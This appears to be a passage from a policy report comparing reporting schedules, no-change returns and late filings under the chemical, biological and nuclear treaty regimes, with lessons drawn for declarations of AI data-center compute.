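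The reporting schedules can also start at different times. In an example in the guidelines, an imaginary country files its first export report, covering 30 April to 30 June 2001, before it files its initial declaration in October. Inspectors therefore learn what the country has sold abroad before they have a list of its workshops. Under the guidelines, the state numbers its declarations in the order it files them to keep the sequence clear.

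The reporting schedule looks more orderly in hindsight than it did during the negotiations. The 1996 draft had states report exports annually, and nobody appears to have tested whether the later quarterly interval was right. Research is still reported annually, although a laboratory can change direction within weeks. The protocol is therefore better evidence that states can manage several deadlines than that these deadlines are the right ones.

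A designer of AI compute declarations would have to decide which of these items AI chips most resemble. Chips are equipment housed in buildings, but operators can count them and move them between sites. If the rules treated chips as part of the building and copied the protocol's annual deadline, a company could install 50,000 chips on 2 January 2026 and its government would not have to report them until 15 May 2027. Under the monthly deadline for nuclear material, the report would be due by 2 March 2026.

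## The Biological Weapons Convention's annual returns

Unlike the deadlines of the CWC and the Additional Protocol, the BWC's single deadline of 15 April each year is not legally binding. States have filed returns on this basis for almost forty years, so only the BWC's record can show whether governments will keep to a schedule nobody enforces.

### Origin and legal status

The BWC's States Parties reassess the treaty at review conferences about every five years. At the second, in September 1986, they agreed on four measures "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 states met the following spring to settle the details. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the UN office that receives the returns, the experts drafted standard forms and agreed that each return should cover the previous calendar year and arrive by 15 April, a deadline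 that has not changed since.

At a later conference in 1991, the States Parties extended the measure on laboratories and added three more, on legislation, past programs and vaccine plants. At another in 2011, they made small changes and deleted form D, on contacts between scientists, so the remaining forms are A, B, C, E, F and G. They have not revised the forms since.

States disagree about how far conference decisions oblige them to file returns. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily reports on BWC meetings, describes a long-running dispute over whether the returns are completely voluntary or whether a politically binding measure carries some duty to take part. Several speakers in August 2025 supported ending the dispute by making the returns mandatory.

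At the same meeting the Unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, said that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were never meant as tools for assessing compliance, according to the United Nations (2025) transcript. He seems to have used "declaration" in the narrow sense of a statement that forms part of a verification system. The returns are still declarations in the broader sense, and the official titles of forms E, F and G all begin with that word. In *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Feakes (2023) had described the returns as the treaty's only formal tool for promoting transparency.

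### What the six forms cover

The rates of change in this table are estimates based on the kind of fact that each form covers.

| Form | What states report | How often the facts are likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories that meet very high safety standards or specialize in work directly related to the treaty, with their location and activities | Sites rarely, activities in most years |
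| A, part 2 | National programs of research and development for biological defense | Most years, as projects begin and end |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, and similar events caused by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern | Every year |
| C | How the state encourages scientists to publish results and put them to peaceful use | Rarely |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | Only when a legislature or ministry acts |
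| F | Past offensive and defensive research programs | Almost never |
| G | Facilities that produce vaccines | Rarely, when a plant opens, closes or changes products |

A single annual deadline suits some of these facts better than others. The history of a weapons program that ended decades ago doesn't change from year to year, so an annual form F is mostly repetition, although a state can tick a box to report nothing new. But annual reporting is slow for the outbreaks covered by form B. An outbreak that begins on 2 January 2026 need not appear in a return until 15 April 2027, 468 days later.

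The information in a return filed on the deadline is 105 days old, between the CWC's 90 days and the Additional Protocol's 135. It is 470 days old just before the next return is due. In practice it can get older, because the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* says that governments may file after the deadline if absolutely necessary, and that a late return is much better than none.

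The rule for the first return is also unclear. In August 2025 Germany asked whether a state that has just joined the treaty should report on the previous year or on the year it joined. Feakes had no precise answer and said it partly depended on the state.

### Reporting an outbreak early

Form B comes closest to an event-driven update. Under the 1986 text, states exchange information on outbreaks that seem unusual in "type, development, place, or time of occurrence". If possible, they include data on the type of disease, the approximate area and the number of cases "as soon as it is available".

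That wording favors speed but sets no limit in days, so nobody can say when a report is late. The CWC's rule for riot control agents has a clear trigger and a 30-day limit. Form B's trigger also requires judgment, because officials have to decide what the normal pattern is before they can say that an outbreak departs from it. The experts of 1987 wrote guidelines on this question.

It is hard to tell whether states send early reports, because the Unit's participation figures count annual returns and an outbreak notice sent in July would not appear in them. A government that doesn't yet know the cause of a strange outbreak might also have reason to wait, since an early report could create the suspicion the measure is supposed to prevent.

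### Who prepares the returns and who reads them

The best evidence on how governments handle the returns comes from a poll that Feakes presented in August 2025. At the end of 2024, the Unit held a workshop in Geneva for national contact points, the officials who deal with BWC matters for their governments. Roughly 90 states took part, and about 60 participants answered the live poll.

Thirty-three percent of respondents said they spent more than two weeks preparing a return, and another 20 percent spent about two weeks. Forty-two percent had been involved in the work for only one or two years. Almost half wanted help, including 10 percent who said they would need a lot of it.

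Far fewer put effort into reading other states' returns. Of those who answered, 29 percent never looked at them, 30 percent hardly ever did and 34 percent sometimes did. Only 7 percent read them regularly, which is about four people in a group of 60.

Feakes warned that the group was not necessarily representative. People who attend a workshop on BWC duties may be keener than their colleagues elsewhere, or may have come because they were struggling. The question about reading returns also went to people who write them, so the poll would have missed analysts in a defense ministry or an intelligence service, who may study the returns closely.

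Independent researchers cannot see most of the returns, although every State Party can. States can make a return public or restrict it to other States Parties, and they restricted 65 percent of the returns filed in 2025 by August. The other 35 percent were public, a share no higher than the 35 to 40 percent made public in 2017 to 2021.

Language is another obstacle. States may file in any of six languages, and there is no budget to translate the returns. Until 2006 the UN printed them as submitted, in a mixed-language volume that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages. An electronic platform relaunched in 2024 now offers machine translation and better search. But states fill in the same forms in different ways, and Germany told the August 2025 meeting that more uniform reports would be easier to compare.

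### Proposals for change, 2023 to 2026

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group began work in 2023, and one of its seven topics includes the returns. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

Proposals to make returns easier to file had wide support. Japan has long promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a state starts with the forms it can complete and adds the rest later. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP, 2023) gives the example of a country that submits only form E, its summary of legislation, in the first year. Germany, Britain and Bhutan backed partial returns in August 2025, and other delegations stressed that full returns should remain the aim. Bhutan said small states lacked technical capacity more than political will.

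States disagreed more about changing the forms. Russia proposed a new form on a state's military medical and biological work in other countries, and wanted form G to include animal vaccines. Britain was open to expanding forms A, E and G and simplifying the cover sheet. Switzerland wanted to examine each form in detail and consider whether some could become legally binding declarations if states ever agreed on a verification system. Iran opposed a new process for updating the forms, saying that updates already happened in practice, although the last update had been 14 years earlier.

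States also differed over what the Unit should do with the contents of the returns. Switzerland wanted the Unit's reports to go beyond counting returns and help states follow trends. Iran was wary and asked for assurance that such a report would not draw on open sources.

The question of verification lay behind these disputes. Algeria and the African Group valued the returns but insisted that they were no substitute for a legally binding agreement that included verification. Russia and Iran took the same view. Switzerland replied, in effect, that nobody knew when such an agreement might come, and that better returns and progress on verification would reinforce each other.

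In October 2025 the chair of the BWC Working Group circulated a compromise, the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). It provided for a training program, a network of experts to help with returns, and step-by-step reports as an interim measure. States would review the forms once in every five-year cycle, starting with the Tenth Review Conference. Ireland had wanted to leave room for an earlier review if a clear need arose.

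The group failed to adopt a final report that December, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). When it met again in February, delegates argued over whether the text should list past proposals for changing the returns. Some had already opposed a similar list of voluntary transparency measures, such as peer reviews. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records the view that the text should include both lists or neither.

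Peru then led small-group talks on a paragraph that balanced the two. On the last day of the August 2026 session, Iran and the United States asked for more time to consider it. The United Nations transcript of the closing meeting shows that Australia also asked for time, then withdrew its objection within the hour. That completed the section on the returns, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

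The agreement is provisional, because no state is committed to any part of the report unless the group adopts all of it. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and the review conference follows in 2027. By then the forms will be 16 years old. The questions in AI compute declarations can also go out of date, as well as the answers. If a form listed chips by model and states could amend the list only every five years, the newest models might be missing from it for most of that time.

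### Do modest returns build confidence?

Even a modest return can be useful to the government that compiles it. Officials have to find out which laboratories and programs their country has and talk to ministries that rarely discuss the BWC with each other. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) points out that this can reveal gaps in a government's own knowledge. Feakes said that the first return is in a way the hardest, which suggests that a state should start with something simple. Many states keep filing once they have started, and 63 filed in each of the six years to 2025.

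Those 63 may, however, be the states that always had the staff and the interest, in which case the returns reflect good habits but did not create them. The Unit credits the recent growth in returns largely to its own outreach, which depends on voluntary donations, and warns that the progress could be reversed without them. This dependence makes the habit of filing fragile, especially when so many contact points are new to the job.

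The lack of a legal duty also makes the information harder to collect. Feakes said that in many countries the contact point has no authority to demand information from other institutions. By contrast, regulations that implement the CWC require American chemical companies to answer their government.

The objection to modest returns is that they can build confidence abroad only if somebody uses them. The poll suggests that few contact points do, and no international body analyzes the contents. Asking for more detail might make the returns more informative, but CBW Events notes that a heavier burden would probably lead to fewer being submitted. More frequent returns would also add to the burden, with the same likely effect. If officials spent two weeks on each of four quarterly returns, they would spend eight weeks a year on documents that few of their counterparts read.

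The defenders reasonably answer that a return can be useful long after it arrives. The platform holds more than 2,300 returns going back to 1987, and a government that suddenly becomes worried about a neighbor can look up what that neighbor said earlier. But the archive's value depends on states filing regularly, and it is a weak reason to read every return each spring.

There is stronger evidence that the returns improve administration at home than that they increase trust abroad, which nobody appears to have measured. In 2025, Belarus asked for clarity about Biocity, a biotechnology park due to open in Lithuania that year, and hoped that Lithuania would provide it through the confidence-building measures. If the park opened on time and its laboratories fall under form A, the first return to cover them was due on 15 April 2026. That return would give Belarus Lithuania's account of the work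 there, but no right to send anyone to check it.

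## Reporting that nothing has changed

Much of what a state declares stays the same from year to year. When a return is due, the state can restate everything, list only the changes, report no changes, report that it has nothing to declare, or send nothing. The options that take the state the least effort tend to create the most work for readers.

| Option | What readers learn | What it costs the filer |
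|---|---|---|
| Full re-declaration | The whole picture on the new reference date, in one document | Collecting and checking every item |
| Changes only | What is new, which they must combine with older documents | Finding the changes and keeping track of earlier returns |
| No-change return | That the previous declaration still holds on the new reference date | Checking every item, then completing one form or box |
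| Nil return | That the state has nothing of the kind to declare | Checking that no site or activity meets the criteria |
| Silence | Nothing certain, since the state may have no changes, nothing to declare or a late return | Nothing at first, but perhaps questions later |

A no-change return, though short, is useful because it updates the date to which a declaration applies. Suppose a state declared three laboratories as of 31 December 2024, and on 15 April 2026 it reports that nothing changed during 2025. Its information is then 105 days old. Without that report, it would be 470 days old.

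Reporting that nothing has changed saves officials only the writing of a full return. They still have to put the same questions to the same ministries. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in its *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), warns that they may need time just to check that there is nothing to amend.

### What each regime requires

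States in the BWC use a cover sheet, Form 0, to report that nothing has changed. The States Parties added it in 1991 to encourage more governments to take part. The BWC Implementation Support Unit says a state should file every year even if it has nothing new to declare. Form 0 has nine rows, one for each form or part of a form. In each row the state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare", and if it ticks the second box it adds the year of its last declaration.

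The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asks officials to write the same words on the form itself instead of leaving it blank. If they have supplied new information, they should leave every box in the row empty. An empty row could therefore mean either that there is new information or that somebody forgot to tick a box.

Article 3 of the Additional Protocol requires a state to report when the information due in its annual update has not changed. The IAEA suggests two standard phrases for the top of a declaration, "Nothing to Declare" and "No Change". Because each nuclear site has its own declaration, a state with five sites can write "No Change" for four and send new entries only for the one that changed.

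The IAEA's guidelines call for a declaration under each article whenever one falls due, so a state that exports no listed equipment would file four one-line null returns a year. These returns are useful because, if a state reports exports for three quarters and sends nothing for the fourth, the IAEA cannot tell whether trade stopped or a return is missing.

The CWC does not require a state with no declarable facilities or activities to file anything, but some do. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), eight states sent nil declarations for 2023 by the March 2024 deadline, and six more sent them later. The eight on-time declarations differed in scope. Luxembourg's covered six of the seven categories that the OPCW tracks, while Cyprus's covered only the list of other chemical production facilities. Counting both simply as "nil"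 would assume more than Cyprus reported.

Since a state with nothing to declare doesn't have to file a report, the OPCW has to find out why a report is missing. In 2024 it contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but sent no report for 2023, and asked whether the activities were still declarable. It knew which states to ask because they had filed the year before. If a country's first plant had crossed the threshold in 2023 and its government hadn't reported it, the OPCW would have had no earlier declaration to prompt a question.

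For Schedule 2 plant sites, the treaty does require a kind of nil return, because its declaration rule covers the past three years. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a site that made more than 1 kilogram of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in 2002 but stayed below every threshold in 2003 and 2004. The company must still file for 2004 and enter "0" for production. The site leaves the record only after two years of zeros, so officials can tell whether a plant has stopped production or its owner has just stopped reporting.

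This exception is easy to overlook. The OPCW had to update a footnote in its handbook to match the treaty's rule on nil declarations for these sites. A 2024 US proposal would extend the idea of nil declarations to AI firms through quarterly affirmations.

### All or nothing for American companies

Governments also have to decide what they will accept from companies when nothing has changed. US officials drafted a *Report Handbook for Locations* for the Additional Protocol while the national regulations were still a proposal. Under the draft, a company that continues its nuclear-related work files either an Annual Update Report or a No Changes Report by 31 January. The No Changes Report is a single form. If anything has changed, the company has to complete the same forms as for its first report and certify that the information is true and complete.

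The company therefore restates either everything or nothing. Each full report can be read without the earlier ones, but a company with one small change has a reason to decide that the change doesn't count. The time saved is modest in any case. The officials estimated that about 129 respondents would spend 3,357 hours a year on all their reports, or about 26 hours each, so no shortcut could save the average respondent much more than three working days a year.

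On the draft's contact form, the company ticks a box to show whether its details are new, changed or unchanged. Officials get the complete details and know whether they need to compare them with last year's. If the company re-declared everything without such a box, officials would have to find any changes themselves.

### Old baselines, copied text and ambiguous ticks

A no-change return repeats any error or omission in the declaration it refers to. South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological weapons program, Project Coast, between 1981 and 1995. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission held a public hearing on the program in the late 1990s, and a 300-page report in 2002 showed that the biological work had been offensive as well as defensive. But Rappert and Gould (2014) found in *Biological Weapons Convention* that South Africa had still not declared an offensive program on form F,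 and that other states had hardly mentioned the omission.

Some of Rappert and Gould's interviewees doubted that the program counted as offensive, because it largely targeted the government's opponents at home. They also thought that fewer than one in ten BWC officials knew about it. Rappert and Gould list "ritualism in form filling" as one result of avoiding such awkward subjects. They chose the case because they knew it well, and stress that other states' returns also conflict with the public record.

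The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asks states to amend form F when newly released documents change their understanding of the past. An official in that position could still report truthfully every year that nothing new had happened, since only the evidence had changed. A no-change return should therefore confirm that officials still believe the earlier declaration, not just that nothing has happened since. The US draft handbook covers errors as well as new events, and requires companies to correct an error within 30 days of finding it.

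A baseline can also be hard to find. Suppose a state last filled in form G in 2016 and has ticked "nothing new" every year since. In 2026 it should give 2016 as the year of its last declaration, but an official might instead enter 2015, the year the 2016 return covered, or 2025, the year of its latest return. Readers who open the 2025 return may find another tick and a reference to 2024, and could have to go back through nine returns before they reach a list of vaccine plants.

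The BWC Implementation Support Unit confirmed in 2022 that states complete the "nothing new" box in different ways. These differences make it harder for the unit to prepare accurate participation figures, which it bases on Form 0. A count of "nothing new" entries would be unreliable for the same reason.

The layout of Form 0 adds to the confusion because it has only one row for the two questions in part 1 of form A. The first question asks about laboratories with the highest level of containment, and the second asks states that have none to give the highest level they do have. A state without a top-level laboratory has nothing to declare under the first question but has an answer to the second, so one official might tick "nothing to declare" and another might leave the row empty, even if their countries had identical laboratories. The Unit suggested that states revise Form 0 at the 2022 review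 conference, but they have not done so.

Copied text is harder to detect than an old baseline. The UN guide recommends starting each return from the previous year's and going through it form by form. In interviews for *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024), several delegations said they worked this way. The interviews covered 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations.

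Reusing old text is sensible if officials check each item. If they don't, they are filing an unchecked no-change return that has a new date and looks like a full re-declaration. This can mislead readers more than a ticked no-change box would, because they will assume that somebody checked every entry. Interviewees told Shearer and colleagues that limited resources could prevent states from checking their returns before filing.

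A form can discourage officials from copying earlier answers by asking for figures they have to look up. The company in BIS's example must find out what it produced in 2004 before it can enter "0". But an official can paste in the same description of a laboratory's work for years without reading it.

### Same building, new chips

An AI data center could change considerably while most of the entries in its declaration stayed the same. Suppose an operator's last full declaration listed 20,000 chips of one model. The operator then removes 12,000 of them and installs 9,000 of a newer model. Each new chip is three times as fast as an old one and uses a third more power. The building, power supply and operator stay the same.

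The site now has 17,000 chips instead of the 20,000 it declared, and they draw the same total power. But its computing capacity has risen by 75 percent, because each of the 9,000 new chips does the work of three old ones. Whether the declaration captures this increase depends on what the site is asked to report.

| Question on the form | Honest answer | Does it reveal the replacement? |
|---|---|---|
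| Has the site changed? | Probably "no", if the official thinks of the building | No |
| Has the power supply changed? | No | No |
| Has the number of chips increased? | No, it has fallen by 3,000 | No |
| Has the operator installed any chips? | Yes | Yes, but replacing one faulty chip gives the same answer |
| How many chips of each type were installed on the reference date? | 8,000 of the old model and 9,000 of the new | Yes |

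If the form asked only the first three questions, an honest operator could file a no-change return and leave the old figure on record. Readers would then underestimate the site's capacity by 43 percent. If the operator filed nothing, readers would have the same wrong figure and no statement to hold the operator to. A nil return, which states that there is nothing to declare, would be false because the site still has chips.

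A changes-only return would list 12,000 chips removed and 9,000 added. Readers could work out the new total if they had the baseline and every list of changes since. A full re-declaration would give them the total directly, if somebody had recounted the chips instead of copying the old list.

A form with separate rows, like Form 0, would suit this site best. The operator could tick "no change" for the building, the power supply and the operator, but would have to enter the number of chips of each type. The chip count is the entry most likely to change and the easiest to get wrong by ticking "no change" from memory.

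Chips also fail, so the count may differ slightly from one return to the next. If the rules require operators to report changes between returns, they could exempt differences below, say, 1 percent of capacity. Operators would then have to measure the difference from the last full declaration. If they measured it from the previous return, a site that grew by 0.9 percent a quarter could report no change for two years, by which time it would be more than 7 percent larger. The US draft handbook does measure changes from the most recent report, but it allows no tolerance, so this problem doesn't arise.

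### When to restate everything

For entries that seldom change, a no-change return is enough if it gives the date of the last full declaration and a named official confirms having checked each entry against current records. In an AI compute declaration, those entries would be the site's location, boundaries, power supply and operator. If a new operator takes over the site, it should make a full declaration rather than confirm figures that someone else compiled. A revised form should also require a full declaration, since old answers may not fit the new questions.

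The three regimes offer little guidance on how often to renew the baseline when nothing of this kind happens. Form 0 lets a state tick "nothing new" for any number of years. The best evidence for annual renewal is that unnecessary CWC inspections fell once states began renewing their lists of other chemical production facilities each year. But those entries are short, and a data center's full declaration would take longer to prepare.

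Staff turnover is a reason not to leave much more than a year between full restatements. Many BWC contact points are new to the job, and if states restated everything only every three years, many of the officials who confirmed a baseline would not have helped compile it. A full restatement once a year is therefore a reasonable default. If returns were quarterly, an operator could report no change to the slow-changing entries at most three times in a row before restating them.

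## Late, missing and incomplete returns

The declaration ages in the earlier examples are calculated as if every state files on the last permitted day. Many states file later, and some never file. The CWC has the fullest public record of late and missing returns, because the OPCW publishes the date each state's return arrived.

### The CWC's record and its counting rules

Eighty-eight states with something to declare filed an annual report (ADPA) on their activities in 2023. The OPCW counts 68 of them, or 77 percent, as on time. Of the 20 late returns, ten arrived within 30 days of the deadline and ten later. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 such states had filed for 2024 by March 2026, 69 of them on time. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline of 31 March 2026.

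The filing dates for 2024 show how late the other 21 states were.

| Delay after 31 March 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | 6 |
| 8 to 30 days | 4 |
| 31 to 90 days | 5 |
| More than 90 days | 6 |

The median delay was 35 days. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia missed the deadline by one day, while Kuwait filed almost a year late, on 30 March 2026. Its return for 2025 was due the next day and arrived on time. An annual cycle leaves enough time for delays like these, since even Kuwait filed before its next return was due. On a quarterly cycle, the six slowest states would still have owed their first return when the next was due.

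In the headline percentages, the OPCW counts a whole return as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline. A return can have several parts, such as a report on Schedule 1 facilities and a set of national totals. The OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2014) counts 56 of 83 states as on time for 2012, but six of the 56 had sent other parts late. If only complete returns counted, the share would fall from 67 to 60 percent. Under the same rule, a government with ten data centers could declare the smallest one in March and the other nine in July, and still be counted as on time.

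The percentages also leave out states that have a declarable plant but never file, because the OPCW divides the number of on-time returns by the number it has received. The share therefore falls as late returns come in. In June 2025 the OPCW reported that 83 states had filed for 2024 by the end of May, 69 of them (83 percent) on time. Seven more states had filed by the following March, which brought the share down to 77 percent. For 2011 the share fell from 74 percent in the first count to 62 percent in a later one. The number of states that filed on time is a safer guide than the percentage, because late returns cannot change it.

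States appear to file forecasts on time more often than reports. For 2025, 41 states filed forecasts with something to declare, and 39 of them (95 percent) sent at least part on time. But far fewer states file forecasts, and those that do have facilities handling the listed chemicals and probably more practiced officials. In a rough test using the OPCW's lists, 36 of the 40 states that declared activities in their forecasts for 2026 (90 percent) had filed their reports for 2024 on time, compared with 33 of the other 50 states that reported (66 percent). Much of the difference between forecasts and reports therefore seems to come from which states file them.

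A late forecast may also do less harm than a late report on past activities, whose information is already 90 days old when the report is due. Three of the 24 Schedule 1 forecasts for 2026 were late, as were two of the 37 for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites. The last, from Belgium, arrived on 5 November 2025, eight weeks before the year began, so inspectors could still use it to plan.

### The 2007 decision on timeliness

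On 27 November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, adopted a decision on late declarations that asked every state to file on time. It also set a deadline of 30 March 2008 for states that had declared activities when they joined but had never filed the annual declarations, and for states that had since discovered activities they had not known about. OPCW staff were to publicize the requirements at regional meetings.

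The OPCW has charted the number of late reports for every year since the treaty entered into force.

| Activities in | Average number of late states | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | 32 | 20 and 48 |
| 2007–2012 | 40 | 34 and 47 |
| 2013–2023 | 18 | 8 and 28 |

The reports for 2007 were the first due after the decision. If the decision had worked quickly, the number of late states should have fallen soon afterwards, but it stayed high for six rounds. The decision may still have helped, because a state that used to send nothing and now files three months late adds one to the count of late states, even though the OPCW is better informed.

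The large fall came with the reports for 2013, but its size is uncertain because the OPCW's figures conflict. The chart shows 39 late states for 2012 and 22 for 2013, a fall of 17. The 2014 status report, whose count ends at the same point in the year, gives 27 late states for 2012, or 33 including those that sent only part of their return late. The fall is only 5 if measured from 27.

About a dozen more states now meet the deadline than in the early 2010s. The number was 54, 55 and 56 for the years 2010 to 2012, and 68, 69 and 66 for 2023 to 2025.

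The figures do not show that the 2007 decision caused the improvement. It applied to every state at once, which leaves no group for comparison, and other efforts overlapped with it. According to the OPCW, the annual conference of the States Parties that year also urged governments to accept help if they had not yet met their duty to implement the treaty at home. In 2010 OPCW staff began meeting individually with the states that had the worst records. The decision may have helped indirectly by giving the staff a reason to keep raising the subject, but the improvement came several years later, which is too long a delay to credit the decision with all of it.

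The largest year-to-year change came from the COVID-19 pandemic, not from policy. The number of late states rose from 8 for 2018 to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in March 2020, as the pandemic began. It had fallen to 15 two rounds later. Filing depends on a few officials in each capital, so it can evidently be disrupted very quickly.

The OPCW's Executive Council still receives regular status reports on whether declarations arrive on time. The Council "noted" the latest one in March 2026, according to the *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The session report lists the delegations that spoke on many other subjects but lists none for this one.

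### Participation in the BWC, and the IAEA's confidential record

BWC returns have also become more punctual. Sixty-seven arrived by the deadline in 2025, compared with 39 in 2020. But the 2020 deadline, 15 April, was only two weeks after the CWC deadline that so many states missed, so the comparison starts from an unusually bad year. States Parties filed 113 returns in all for the 2024 round, and as of August 2025, 35 States Parties had never filed one.

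These figures are not directly comparable with the OPCW's. The BWC asks all of its nearly 190 States Parties for a return, even those with nothing to declare, so 113 returns represent about 60 percent participation. The CWC's 77 percent covers only states that had something to declare and eventually filed. A roughly equivalent BWC figure is the share of all returns received that arrived on time, which would be 59 percent for 2025 if that round reached the same total as the 2024 round.

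The two treaties differ more in missing returns than in late ones. According to the OPCW, every CWC State Party except Tonga had filed its initial declaration by May 2025. Tonga's had been due in July 2003. The CWC's legal force probably explains part of the difference, but the OPCW also has far more staff to pursue missing declarations than the small BWC office in Geneva.

No public record of this kind exists for the Additional Protocol. The IAEA gives its member states a detailed Safeguards Implementation Report every year but keeps it confidential. The published summary groups states by the agency's conclusions about their nuclear material and does not give the dates their declarations arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many protocol declarations are late, or whether the quarterly export reports arrive on time more often than the annual updates.

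### Returns that arrive incomplete

A return filed on time may still be badly incomplete. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and filed its initial declaration on 23 October, about three weeks before the deadline. The OPCW then found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration and formed a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve them. The Council was still receiving reports on the team's work in March 2026.

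For ordinary industry, outsiders can see when a CWC return arrived but usually not what it contained, because states can mark the contents confidential. The OPCW can partly check the contents by comparing exporters' and importers' trade figures. A mismatch may be innocent, as when a cargo is at sea at the end of December, but it may also mean that an importing company failed to report to its government or that somebody diverted the cargo.

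Late filing delays these comparisons. Of the 21 late returns for 2024, 19 included national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals, which contain the trade figures. Kuwait's totals arrived 454 days after the end of the year they covered. Any state that had reported trade with Kuwait in those chemicals had to wait as long for a matching figure, even if it filed on time. Until then, the OPCW could not tell an incomplete return from a missing one.

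Trade figures also reveal only some omissions. If the exporter and the importer both leave out a shipment, their totals still match. A batch made and used in the same country never appears in trade figures. The comparison is therefore a good test of how well a government collects data on its traders, but weak evidence that it has declared every plant.

Researchers can compare the Biological Weapons Convention returns that states make public with other sources. Rappert and Gould's findings about South Africa came from such a comparison, and Shearer and colleagues' interviews suggest that gaps also arise when returns go unchecked. Neither study measured how many returns are incomplete.

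Earlier deadlines under the Additional Protocol would not help a government declare laboratories and workshops it does not know about. They might make such omissions more likely, because officials would have less time to look for these sites.

### Why states file late

Governments that missed CWC deadlines have given the OPCW five reasons: they lacked the necessary legislation, could not identify the activities they had to declare, had trouble collecting the data, had trouble preparing the declaration, or could not get it to The Hague in time. According to the OPCW, 12 of the 14 states that gave reasons for 2011 cited the last of these, the logistics of sending the return. For 2012, 8 of 11 cited logistics, alone or along with another difficulty. No state blamed a lack of legislation in either year.

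These answers are weak evidence about the true causes. Twenty-two of the 33 states that sent at least part of their 2012 reports late gave no explanation. Logistics is also an easy reason to admit to, since it implies that the work was finished. A government without the legal power to question companies may have nothing to send, and would then be counted as missing rather than late. Many BWC contact points similarly lack the power to demand information from other institutions.

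Fewer governments mentioned preparing declarations and collecting data, the categories that cover staff shortages and slow companies. Unwillingness is not on the list, but a government that was stalling would be unlikely to admit it.

The filing dates suggest that states that file late one year are often late the next. Of the 21 states that were late for 2024, 14 were missing from the list of those on time for 2025, compared with 10 of the 69 that had been on time for 2024. Some of these 24 states may have had nothing left to declare, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Repeated delays are more likely to come from a lasting problem, such as a small office or a slow approval process, than from an accident.

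Denmark, Ireland and Singapore were among the 14, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Ireland had also warned the OPCW that its report for 2023 might be late, and both Ireland and Singapore gave such a warning for 2025. A government with capable officials may still give a treaty return low priority, or face a deadline that does not suit its procedures. Ireland's report for 2024 was only two days late and Singapore's only four, so both might have met a slightly later deadline without filing any sooner.

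### What has brought returns in

Every January, the OPCW reminds all States Parties of the coming deadline. It also holds regional meetings and training courses. Reminders cost little, but the OPCW has sent them both in years when many states filed late and in years when few did, so they cannot explain why the number changed. Training may help new officials, although its effect on filing dates is hard to separate from that of other factors.

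The evidence for meetings with individual governments is better. From early 2010, OPCW staff met representatives of states that had filed more than 30 days late at least twice since the 2007 decision. According to the OPCW, 11 states filed their reports for 2010 more than 30 days late, and after such meetings five of them filed on time for 2011. The staff credited the meetings with similar improvements the following year.

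Some of these states would probably have improved anyway, since a very bad year is often followed by a better one. Of the 20 states that were more than 30 days late for 2011, five were on time for 2012. Of the 11 that were this late for 2024, three were on time for 2025. The groups are small, and the OPCW still offers individual help, so none of them shows what would happen without it. But about a quarter of the late states recovered in both 2012 and 2025, which makes the earlier result of five out of eleven less impressive.

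Early counts also overstated the improvement. In 2012 the OPCW reported that the number of states more than 30 days late had fallen from 19 for 2009 to 11 for 2010, but by its 2014 report, further returns had raised the 2010 figure to 16. Comparing three-year periods is more reliable. States filed 60 reports more than 30 days late for 2007 to 2009 and 49 for 2010 to 2012, and the number of states that were this late more than once fell from 18 to 13. The improvement was real but limited, and it is consistent with the meetings having helped.

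The OPCW has had more success with missing initial declarations. In May 2012 ten states still owed one. The staff then concentrated on these cases, writing to the governments and meeting their representatives at OPCW events. In 2013 Guinea-Bissau, Tuvalu and Cape Verde filed declarations that were five, nine and ten years overdue. After such long delays, the timing suggests that the staff's efforts probably prompted the filings. However, a state has to make an initial declaration only once, so these cases do not show that individual attention can get a state to file on time every year.

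Asking states about missing returns may help too. By the end of May 2025, the OPCW had contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but had not yet filed for 2024. Seven more states with something to declare filed over the next ten months. The OPCW doesn't name the eight, so the seven may include states it hadn't contacted, but the later filings suggest that states often respond to such questions eventually.

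States rarely warn the OPCW before they miss a deadline, although the 2007 decision asked them to. Of the states that sent at least part of their reports late, 14 of 20 explained the delay for 2011 and 11 of 33 did for 2012. Only Ireland had given notice by the deadline for the 2023 reports, though 20 states were late. The recent counts stop at the deadline and may miss later explanations. No state asked for help in meeting its deadlines in 2013, whereas almost half the BWC contact points in the 2024 poll said they wanted help with their returns. Officials may find it easier to admit difficulty in an anonymous poll than in a letter from their government.

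If logistical problems cause as many late returns as states claim, electronic filing should help. The OPCW runs an encrypted system for sending confidential declarations, and 43 states had used it for their 2024 reports by the end of May 2025. Comparing their filing dates with those of other states would help show whether the system makes states more punctual, although better-organized states may be more likely to adopt it.

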